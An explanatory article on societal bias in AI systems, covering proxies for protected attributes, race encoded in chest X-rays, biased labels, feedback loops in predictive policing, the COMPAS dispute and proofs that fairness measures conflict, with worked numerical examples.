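# Societal bias in AI: whether it can be screened out, and why it is hard to trace

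## What societal bias is and how it gets into an AI system

Societal bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a society's unequal treatment or depiction of social groups, passed through data into the outputs of AI systems. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which developers train a program called a model on a large set of past examples instead of writing out rules, and then apply it to new cases. Lenders use such models to assess loan applications, employers use them to sort job applicants, and some US courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. If the examples come from a society that treated groups unequally, the model can repeat that treatment, even if nobody intends it and the data doesn't record anyone's race or sex.

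The harm can be a lost job or loan, or a demeaning picture of a group. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when users search for African American names. The stereotype is itself a harm, and if a lender sees the advertisements and then turns an applicant down, the applicant also loses a loan.

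### Societal bias and statistical error

People often blame such results on "biased data", a phrase that covers two faults. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) defines one of them, statistical bias, as a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it currently is. Some of the mismatch comes from sampling. A lender knows which of its borrowers repaid, but it cannot know whether the people it turned away would have. Some comes from measurement. Police records count arrests rather than crimes, so a group that officers watch more closely will look more criminal than it is.

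Societal bias can remain even when sampling and measurement are perfect. Mitchell and colleagues imagine measuring crime without error. The data would be free of statistical bias, but the crime rates would still reflect objectionable social arrangements, including the way a society defines crime. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) makes the same distinction using redlining, the refusal of mortgages in certain neighbourhoods, often because of the race of the people living there. Redlining left people in different homes than they would have had without discrimination. A database that lists their addresses correctly therefore still contains societal bias, and one that gets some groups' addresses wrong more often than others' contains statistical bias as well.

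Better data can correct statistical bias but not societal bias, which it may only record more accurately. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should therefore show 5% women. Google decided it should not, and raised the share. That was a judgement about what the results ought to look like, which no measurement could have settled. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) calls societal bias a "vast amorphous terrain", and critics who find the concept loose have a point, because what counts as societal bias depends on which inequalities people consider unjust.

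The two faults can also look identical in a dataset. An unrepresentative sample can create a link between sex and length of work experience that does not exist in the population, while a history of unequal treatment can create the same link in the population itself. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that analysts generally do not know which type of bias affects their data, and that their interpretation depends on prior assumptions. They can tell the two apart only if they know how the data came about.

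### One hiring system, from old decisions to new ones

Suppose an insurance company wants software to rank applicants for jobs as claims handlers. For ten years, its managers slightly preferred men when hiring, and women heard about this, so fewer of them applied. Both the hiring decisions and the pool of applicants are skewed before anyone builds the software. A fairness test on the applicants alone would miss the women who decided not to apply.

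The company has kept the application forms, which list education, previous jobs, gaps in employment and postcode. It deletes the column for sex because sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic like race, age or disability whose use in decisions is restricted by law. Other columns are proxies, which are permitted information that partly reveals a protected attribute. Long gaps in employment are more common among women, who more often stop work to care for children, and in a segregated city a postcode often indicates race. Deleting the protected attribute leaves these proxies in the data, and researchers have proved that deletion alone can fail to remove bias.

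Next the company needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. The company wants to predict good work, but it only has the ratings that managers gave new employees after a year, and only for people it hired. Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women were rated "good". These percentages are the two groups' base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome. If managers rated women lower than men for the same work, that explains part of the gap, but the model is trained as if the ratings were accurate.

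Collecting more data does not help when the labels themselves are prejudiced, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and she reduces the problem by adding more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates as less suitable than male ones. He also adds more records of women, but nothing changes because his label is a human assessment of quality, and the new records contain the same prejudice as the old.

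Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible on average. A group that makes up 5% of the records has little influence on that average, so the model can predict poorly for it even when 5% is its true share of the population. A single model can also predict poorly when the same fact means different things in different groups. An employment gap, for example, may follow a dismissal in one group and a birth in another. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias. A later version of their framework, summarised in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), adds learning bias, in which modelling choices widen performance gaps between groups.

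The finished model gives each new applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the company interviews everyone above 70. That cutoff affects how many people from each group get an interview. Before launch, the company checks the scores against old records that it held back from training. But those records contain ratings from the same managers, so a model that has learned their preferences will do well on the test.

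Finally, a recruiter sees the score beside the application. She may trust high scores for men but second-guess them for women. Or she may stop reading applications and let the score decide. *ECHO* (2025) lists this shift from assistance to automatic use as a form of deployment bias. Records of the people she hires are then used to train the next model.

Suppose a woman scores 62 and gets no interview. The managers' old preferences, her employment gap, the slanted ratings or the limited data on women could each have lowered her score, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

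### How a language model differs

The insurance company's model has a short list of inputs and one label. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has neither, and bias can enter it in other ways.

Its developers begin with pretraining, in which they train the model to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge amount of text from websites, books and other sources. Nobody has to label this text, because the correct answer is whatever comes next in it. To predict well, the model has to learn patterns in who appears in which role. If most sentences about nurses continue with "she", the model will learn to give "she" a higher probability, even though few of those sentences would seem prejudiced on their own.

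The next stage is post-training, in which people write example answers or pick the better of two answers. Sometimes another AI model does the picking, guided by written principles. The developers then train the language model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. This can suppress stereotypes the model learned from its training text, but it can also introduce the preferences of the raters or of whoever wrote the principles.

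Finally, someone uses the model by giving it a prompt, the text it responds to. An employer might paste in a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant. The employer hasn't trained a model and has no past decisions to inspect, but the wording of the request, the job description and the name on the CV can all affect the answer. Another employer with a different prompt may get different results from the same model.

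Errors are also harder to define without a label. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) describes a stereotype in a generative model as a shift of the average output away from an externally specified reference. If a model writes 100 stories about nurses and 97 of the nurses are women, the size of the bias depends on whether the reference is the real share of women in nursing or an even split. The paper classifies such stereotypes as feedback effects, which arise after repeated contact between model and users. Its category of historical bias, inequality encoded in bodies of text, seems to fit at least as well, since the stereotypes are in the pretraining text before anyone uses the model.

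### Where screening can act

Screening means any attempt to catch or remove bias, and it can act on the data, the model or the output. Suresh and Guttag sort the technical methods the same way. At the insurance company, an engineer working on the data could give more weight to the records of women with good ratings. An engineer working on the model could add a penalty to the training procedure, so that the model fits the labels as well as it can while keeping the gap between men's and women's scores small. An engineer working on the output could leave the model unchanged and set different cut-offs for men and women.

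Developers can filter a language model's pretraining text or train the model further. They can also change its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. They or their customers can check and rewrite its answers.

All these methods need information that the records may not contain. To reweight the data, the engineer must decide which records are misleading. To penalise a gap between men and women, she must know who is a man and who is a woman, so the deleted column must be restored. Separate cut-offs also make a person's sex part of the decision itself. Researchers call such changes mitigation when they aim to reduce a measured bias. A bias audit measures that bias by testing a system for unequal results across groups.

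### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest audit compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants that a system approves or passes on. Suppose the insurance company receives 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and its software passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

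30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

The software fails the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The rule dates from 1978 and is part of the federal guidelines on employee selection. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024 edition) applies these guidelines to race, sex and ethnic group but not to age or disability. The agency is now close to withdrawing them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

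The four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates without accounting for how many people applied. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have pointed to discrimination against men.

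An auditor also needs a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For the insurance company, Fisher's exact test, a standard method that US courts have used, gives less than one time in a hundred. If only ten men and ten women had applied, and five men and three women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 65 times in a hundred. Auditors call a gap adverse impact when it fails the four-fifths rule and chance is unlikely to explain it. Under the guidelines, however, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small.

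Rates can also look equal when people are grouped by race alone or by sex alone, but still be low for Black women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw identified this problem in failed employment lawsuits, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to machine learning.

Adverse impact does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, such as rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice shuts out one group more than another. It can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate if the employer cannot justify the practice by the needs of the job, though the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disputes this reading of the law in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

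### Three meanings of "unbiased"

When a company calls its system unbiased, it may mean that the system treats like records alike, so two applicants with identical forms get identical scores. It may mean that the predictions match the records, so about 70% of the women given a 70% chance of a good rating turn out to have one, and the same holds for men. Or it may mean that outcomes are equal across groups, with similar shares of men and women reaching the interview.

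The insurance company's software could meet the first two standards and fail the third, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as unbiased while a rejected applicant truthfully called it biased. None of the standards is enough on its own. Two equally able people may have different records if one of them spent two years at home with a child. Predictions that match the managers' ratings also reproduce the managers' prejudices. Equal results are a poor goal in some settings. Suresh and Guttag point out that predictions independent of sex or race may make sense in hiring but not in medicine, where both can matter for understanding a patient's symptoms.

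Ahmad and colleagues try to cover every meaning of bias at once by counting a system as biased if any widely accepted fairness measure shows a difference above zero for some protected attribute. Hardly any system could pass this test, since chance alone leaves small differences between groups.

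## What can be proved about proxies, biased records and feedback

The insurance company deleted the column for sex, checked its software against the managers' old ratings, and planned to retrain it on the people it hired. Mathematical proofs can show how each step may fail, even if every column looks harmless and no clerk made a mistake. The proofs use simplified models, so they establish what can happen and what no test could rule out, but not how often such failures occur.

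### Proxies that add up

Permitted facts can together reveal a deleted attribute. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this redundant encoding, which occurs when a test on the permitted facts is, in practice, equivalent to a test for membership of the protected group. It defeats "fairness through blindness", their term for ignoring attributes such as sex or race. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study had already predicted this from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Such an encoding can affect decisions without anyone knowing it exists.

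Weak clues become strong ones in combination. Suppose the company holds several facts about each applicant, and each fact alone points to the right sex 80% of the time, for men and women alike. If the clues err independently of each other, a majority vote of three is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

A vote of three clues is right about 90% of the time, a vote of five about 94%, and a vote of nine about 98%. If an engineer finds and deletes two of the five clues, accuracy only falls back to 90%. Real clues overlap, as postcode and income do, so each new one adds less than in this example, but a real dataset may have hundreds of columns.

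The model never has to guess anyone's sex for this to matter. Training looks for whatever combination of inputs reduces its errors, and if the old ratings differ by sex, anything that tracks sex will do so. Suppose 50% of the men and 30% of the women have a good rating, there are as many women as men, and the clues have no bearing on the rating except through sex. A model that sees the deleted column would score men 20 points higher on average. A model that sees only one of the clues still scores them about 7 points higher. With a vote of three clues the gap is about 13 points, and with five it is about 16. (The gap is 20 × (2p − 1)², where p is the accuracy of the vote.)

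Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that banning the obvious proxies will do little. If a suspect characteristic really does predict the outcome, a system without those proxies will find less intuitive ones.

Deleting every column correlated with a protected attribute does not solve the problem either, because many of those columns matter to the decision. Years of experience, for example, may correlate with sex and also help someone assess a claim. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, finds no obvious point at which a relevant fact becomes too closely correlated with a protected attribute to use, and no obvious degree of relevance that would excuse the correlation. The problem can arise without anyone being prejudiced, which is one reason Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*,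 conclude that a solution will take more than "best efforts to stamp out prejudice and bias".

Dwork and colleagues propose the opposite of blindness. Someone first defines a distance between any two people, from 0 to 1, that measures how different they are for the purpose of the decision. The system must then give similar people similar chances:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two applicants, M(x) and M(y) are their probabilities of each outcome, and D is the difference between those probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may be 60% and 70%, but not 60% and 80%. If the distance ignores postcode, two applicants who differ only in postcode must have the same chances. A regulator or civil rights organisation might supply the distance. Dwork and colleagues call finding it one of the most challenging aspects of their framework,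 and accept that in practice it may only be society's best current approximation.

An auditor needs the protected attribute itself, at least for a sample of people, to find out how much the remaining columns reveal about it. She can then train a second model to predict sex from those columns and see how often it is right. A company that never recorded sex cannot run this check. The law also creates a conflict, as Cofone points out in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, because a decision-maker must not consider protected attributes to avoid disparate treatment, but must consider them to avoid disparate impact.

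### Race in medical images

A model can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, even though the image has no race column to delete and radiologists have generally believed that it does not show race. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. It was up to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

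The team then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks still did well after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the image to remove bone density, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. They also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Even when images were reduced to four by four pixels, the results were better than chance. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to make a model "colorblind" by removing racial information from medical images.

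Their evidence has gaps. They left out Hispanic patients, whom hospitals recorded inconsistently, and Native American patients, who were too few. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays had reached an AUC of only 0.66. Later researchers have found part of the signal. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), a model can identify race from a grayscale histogram, which only counts how many pixels have each shade, and technical settings such as the patient's position contribute a good deal. But *AI alignment in medical imaging* (August 2026) still describes the exact mechanism as unclear.

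This ability has also appeared in a model that was not trained for it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined CheXzero, which learned from chest X-rays and the accompanying reports without any diagnostic labels. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, without changing the model itself. The classifier identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three experienced radiologists who saw the same 480 images did only slightly better than chance. CheXzero was about as accurate as radiologists at finding disease, but how often it missed disease differed more between groups than it did for radiologists.

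This does not prove that CheXzero missed disease because it encoded race, since a network can encode information that it never uses in its diagnosis. The best evidence of a connection comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), for which Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on one hospital's chest X-rays, using various settings. Models that encoded more about age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. When the task was recognising a healthy chest, the correlation for age was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. But a correlation across models does not show that the encoding caused the gaps, and age and race are also related to disease itself. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (June 2026) notes that there is far more evidence that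 models encode such attributes than that the encoding drives their findings.

Disease does not seem to be the whole explanation. *SHORTKIT-ML*, an April 2026 toolkit, applies 13 detection methods to a model's internal representation of each image. When its developers compared only patients with the same diagnosis, about half the methods still detected a racial signal. Without three methods that flag everything, the share was about a third, which the developers call moderate agreement.

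Developers can weaken the encoding, if not remove it. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, reduced demographic structure by 59% on a measure they devised, with a slight loss of accuracy. Such a repair may not hold at another hospital. In the 2024 experiments, researchers closed most gaps at the hospital where the models were trained. When they tested the same models on images from elsewhere, the models that had been fairer at the original hospital were less fair in five of 16 combinations of disease and patient group.

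### Two worlds with the same records

An auditor who knows everyone's race and sex still cannot tell whether the labels are right. Suppose a company's file covers 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and lists 500 people in A and 300 in B as good workers. Two different histories could produce this file. In one, each group has 500 good workers, but the managers wrongly recorded two fifths of those in group B, chosen at random, as poor. In the other, group B has only 300 good workers, and the managers judged everyone correctly.

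No test on the file can separate the two worlds, because the same file always gives the same result. A test that correctly reports bias in the first world will also report it, falsely, in the second. Adding randomness to the test does not help, because it would then report bias equally often in both worlds.

Adding columns to the file doesn't help distinguish the two worlds either. Suppose the file includes exam scores, and in the first world 80% of group B's high scorers are good workers. The managers overlooked two fifths of those good workers, so the records list only 48% of the high scorers as good. The records would be the same in a second world where 48% of the high scorers are good and the managers overlooked nobody. We can construct a matching second world in this way for any column or combination of columns. Adding people doesn't help either, because each new member of group B has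 a 30% chance of a good record in both worlds. In the first world, that is the 50% who are good workers multiplied by the 60% of them the managers recognize. The insurance company's check against held-back records fails for the same reason.

A small amount of outside information can show which of the two worlds is real. The company could reassess the work of some of the 700 people in group B whom the managers recorded as poor. In the first world, 200 of the 700 (29%) are good workers, and in the second none are. If the first world were real, the chance of finding no good workers in a random sample of 20 would be about one in a thousand. The new assessment has to be independent of the old prejudice, because a second manager with the same preferences would confirm the ratings. In policing, a survey of residents about crime can serve as the independent measure. A hospital that uses health spending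 as its label for illness can compare spending with medical tests.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

Where nobody has such information, people make an assumption instead, often without saying so. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe two such assumptions in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. The paper distinguishes the qualities a decision is supposed to depend on, called the construct space, from the measurements that stand in for them, called the observed space. For example, a college may want to admit students with perseverance but have only a questionnaire score. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim about how well the measurements match it must rest on something other than direct observation.

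One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are accurate up to a small error. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a system can be fair to individuals if it treats people with similar data similarly. This guarantee requires graded decisions, such as a score or a probability, because a yes-or-no cut-off always separates some people who are nearly identical.

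The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so any large difference in the data is measurement error. Under this assumption, a system that gives the groups similar outcomes does not discriminate. In a moral version of the assumption, the groups do differ at the time of the decision, but the difference comes from circumstances, such as bad schools, that should not count against an applicant. The mathematics is the same in both versions, but evidence could refute only the first.

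A mistake in either direction harms someone. If the 500 good workers in group B exist but the company trusts its file, it turns away good applicants. If the file is right and the company equalises outcomes anyway, better-qualified people in group A lose places to less-qualified people in group B, which Friedler and colleagues also count as discrimination. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes the same point about reoffending, since courts typically cannot know whether two groups with different arrest rates offend equally often.

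### When a fairness constraint recovers the right answer

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness rule can sometimes make a model more accurate, so it can help even an employer who cares only about accuracy. Their rule, equal opportunity, requires the model to approve the same share of people with positive records in each group.

Suppose the company's file covers 1,000 people in each group, half with strong application forms and half with weak ones. If 80% of the people with strong forms and 20% of those with weak forms are actually good workers, each group has 400 + 100 = 500 good workers. The managers overlook two fifths of the good workers in group B, so the records for that group list 240 good workers with strong forms and 60 with weak ones.

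Ordinary training minimizes how often the model's decisions differ from the records. Among group B's 500 strong forms, the records list 240 people as good and 260 as poor, so rejecting all 500 produces the fewest differences. The model also rejects the weak forms, so it accepts nobody from group B.

The constraint requires the model to approve the same share of the people listed as good in each group. Approving the strong forms meets it, since this approves 400 of the 500 people listed as good in group A and 240 of the 300 in group B, or 80% in each. The managers overlooked people at random, so those who kept a good record are a fair sample of all the good workers, and the 80% rate applies to all the good workers too. Rejecting everyone in both groups would also satisfy the constraint, but the model would then disagree with the records 800 times instead of 520.

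| Training method | Disagreements with the records | Real errors if the records overlook good workers | Real errors if the records are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| With equal opportunity | 520 | 400 | 520 |

The company would think, from its own records, that the constraint had made the model slightly worse. The constraint has prevented 300 errors if the managers overlooked people, and added 20 if they did not. These figures depend on the numbers in this example, and a more informative application form would change them. For example, if 90% of strong applicants were good workers, even a model trained without the constraint would approve group B's strong forms.

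The general theorem rests on several assumptions. The best possible rule approves the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, which implies equal base rates. Its errors fall evenly across each group, as do the managers' oversights. The amount of data is unlimited, and the model may use group membership or infer it. Finally, group A must be large enough, and the forms informative enough, to satisfy this condition:

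(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best rule, and ν is the share of group B's positives that the records miss. In the example, r is 0.5, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.4, which gives 0.28, so the constraint works. If group B makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule errs less than a quarter of the time, the constraint works as long as the records don't miss all of group B's positives. If the condition fails, rejecting everyone becomes the model's best option.

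Closely related rules do not work as well. Equalised odds also requires the model to approve the same share of people with negative records in each group. In the example, the right rule approves 100 of group A's 500 recorded negatives, or 20%, and 260 of group B's 700, or 37%, because many of group B's negatives are good workers who were wrongly recorded, so it violates equalised odds. An engineer could instead give each positive record in group B a weight of 700 ÷ 300, or about 2.3, so that positives make up half of the group's total weight, as in group A. This also recovers the right rule, but she can only calculate the weight by assuming that the true rates are equal.

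Reweighting fails when two faults in the data cancel out. Blum and Stangl describe a case in which a quarter of each group is truly positive. In a group B of 400 people, 100 are positive and 300 negative. Two thirds of the negatives are missing from the file, and half of the positives are recorded as negative. The file then holds 200 people, 50 of them listed as positive, which is again a quarter. The two groups' recorded rates match, so an auditor who compared only the rates would miss both faults.

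*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any distribution of data and any family of models. It still assumes that the most accurate model on the true data satisfies equal opportunity, and it requires that model to be robust in a sense the paper defines. The constraint gives the right answer if the first of the two worlds is real, but it can't detect whether it is, so someone needs other grounds for believing that before relying on it.

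### Feedback in predictive policing

Outside information gets harder to find when a system's own decisions determine what enters the records. Suppose two districts always have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. Each day they send their only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, where it records one more. After 100 days, they have recorded 111 incidents in the first district and 10 in the second. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 52% to 92%, although every entry is true and the amount of crime in the two districts never differed.

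Kristian Lum and William Isaac found a similar effect in a 2016 simulation of PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other US cities then used to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the simulation. PredPol treats crime like earthquakes, so each recorded incident raises the predicted rate nearby for a while. Lum and Isaac fed it past records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with an estimate of drug use based on public health surveys. The program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated rate of crime. These neighbourhoods were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). The simulation does not measure what PredPol did in Los Angeles.

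Ensign and colleagues explain the effect with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day, the patrol goes to the district whose colour is drawn. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Unlike the rule in the example above, this one still sends some patrols to the district with fewer records.

Even so, the urn model's patrol shares need not match the districts' shares of crime. If the districts have equal crime, each one's share of patrols eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting counts. With 11 and 10 balls at the start, the first district ends up with between 42% and 63% of patrols about two times in three. If the crime rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets almost all the patrols. For example, with crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the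 other, the second should get about 52% of patrols, but its share provably tends to 100%.

Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues tested this with two Oakland districts, the busier of which should have received 56.7% of patrols. When their urn model used only crimes that officers discovered, it sent every patrol to the busier district. Their formula gives about 60% when reports and discoveries count equally, which is close to the correct share but generously assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

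The proposed correction is to discard discoveries in proportion to the patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, 90 of 100 patrols go to the first, and each patrol records one incident. The police then drop 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's:

90 × 10% = 9 and 10 × 90% = 9

The counts are equal again, as they should be. The filter keeps residents' reports because patrols did not produce them. The police can apply it to the data without changing the program. In multi-year simulations of PredPol, the filtered version's predictions fluctuated widely around the correct ratio.

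The filter only works if each district gets some patrols. If the patrol always went to the district with the higher count, the police would have to discard everything they found in the first district and would find nothing in the second, so the records would stay at 11 and 10. The proof also assumes that a patrol finds crime at its true rate. If officers stop people more readily in one district than in the other, they will record more crime there on every visit, and the filter will not remove that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if this assumption is false.

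Collecting data in ways that don't depend on the system's own decisions breaks the feedback loop. Police can send a few patrols to districts chosen at random, or compare their records with surveys of residents. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, though it would lose money on some of those loans.

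## What can be proved about conflicting measures of fairness

Even a company with accurate records has to decide what to compare when it checks a system for bias. It can compare groups by how often the system's warnings come true, how often it wrongly warns about people who would have done well, or how often it fails to warn about people who go on to do badly. Researchers have proved that a system can rarely pass all three comparisons at once, even though they sound like the same demand for equal treatment. The proofs grew out of an argument about a score that American courts use.

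### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its questionnaire covers topics such as earlier arrests, housing and employment, but not race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an analysis of the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The reporters looked up which defendants the police arrested for a new offence within two years, and treated any score above 4 as "higher risk".

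| Measure | Meaning | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

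ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, relied on the predictive values instead. People with a higher-risk rating reoffended about equally often in both groups. The company's *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated. Calibration makes a similar comparison at every score. If a tool is calibrated, Black and white defendants who both score 7, for example, are equally likely to reoffend.

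The two sides calculated their rates over different groups of people. A judge sees the rating and wants to know what share of people with that rating will reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely people like him are to get a bad rating anyway. ProPublica argued in its reply to the company that a tool that serves judges well can look very different to the people it misclassifies.

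According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the data behind the table raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts the predictive values, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. All the figures in the table are based on arrests rather than offences.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic connects the four rows of the table. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is pN, and the tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

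FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.7 and the FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group the base rate is 30%. The tool flags 210 of the 300 who reoffend and 90 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of about 13%.

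An engineer can equalise the false positive rates, but then either the PPV or the share of reoffenders caught must differ between the groups. If she lowers the first group's rate to 13% and keeps the PPV at 70%, the tool will catch only 30% of that group's reoffenders instead of 70%. She could instead set the false positive and false negative rates to 30% in both groups. Then 70% of the flags in the first group would be right, but only 50% of those in the second.

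Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that stand for probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
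- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate. If x is the average score of people who have the outcome and y that of people who do not, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to:

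y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

y equals 1 − x when the base rate is 50%, and about 0.43 × (1 − x) when it is 30%. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. The other exception is equal base rates. A method can then meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, though that would not help tell people apart.

The proof does not depend on a computer, so it applies equally to a judge's own estimates. Equal selection rates are harder to combine with the other measures, because even perfect prediction does not produce them. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other were good workers, a perfect hiring model would select those shares, and its impact ratio of 0.6 would fail the four-fifths rule.

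### How much the conflict matters in practice

The theorems rule out meeting all the measures at once. They do not prevent an engineer from narrowing any one gap, and they do not establish how much the other gaps would then widen. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a method can nearly meet the three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal, though "nearly" can cover a wide range.

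*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if groups may differ by up to five percentage points on each measure. Suppose the base rate is 50% in the first group and 40% in the second. If both groups have a positive predictive value of 70% and a false negative rate of 30%, their false positive rates are 30% and 20%. If the positive predictive values are instead 72% and 68%, and the false negative rates 32% and 28%, the false positive rates become 26% and 23%, and no measure differs by more than four points between the groups.

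If overall accuracy replaces PPV as the third measure, the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that can meet the limits is exactly 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε², where γ is the permitted difference and ε is the base-rate gap, which is larger than γ. With a permitted difference of five points, the share is 75% when base rates differ by 20 points and 44% when they differ by 40.

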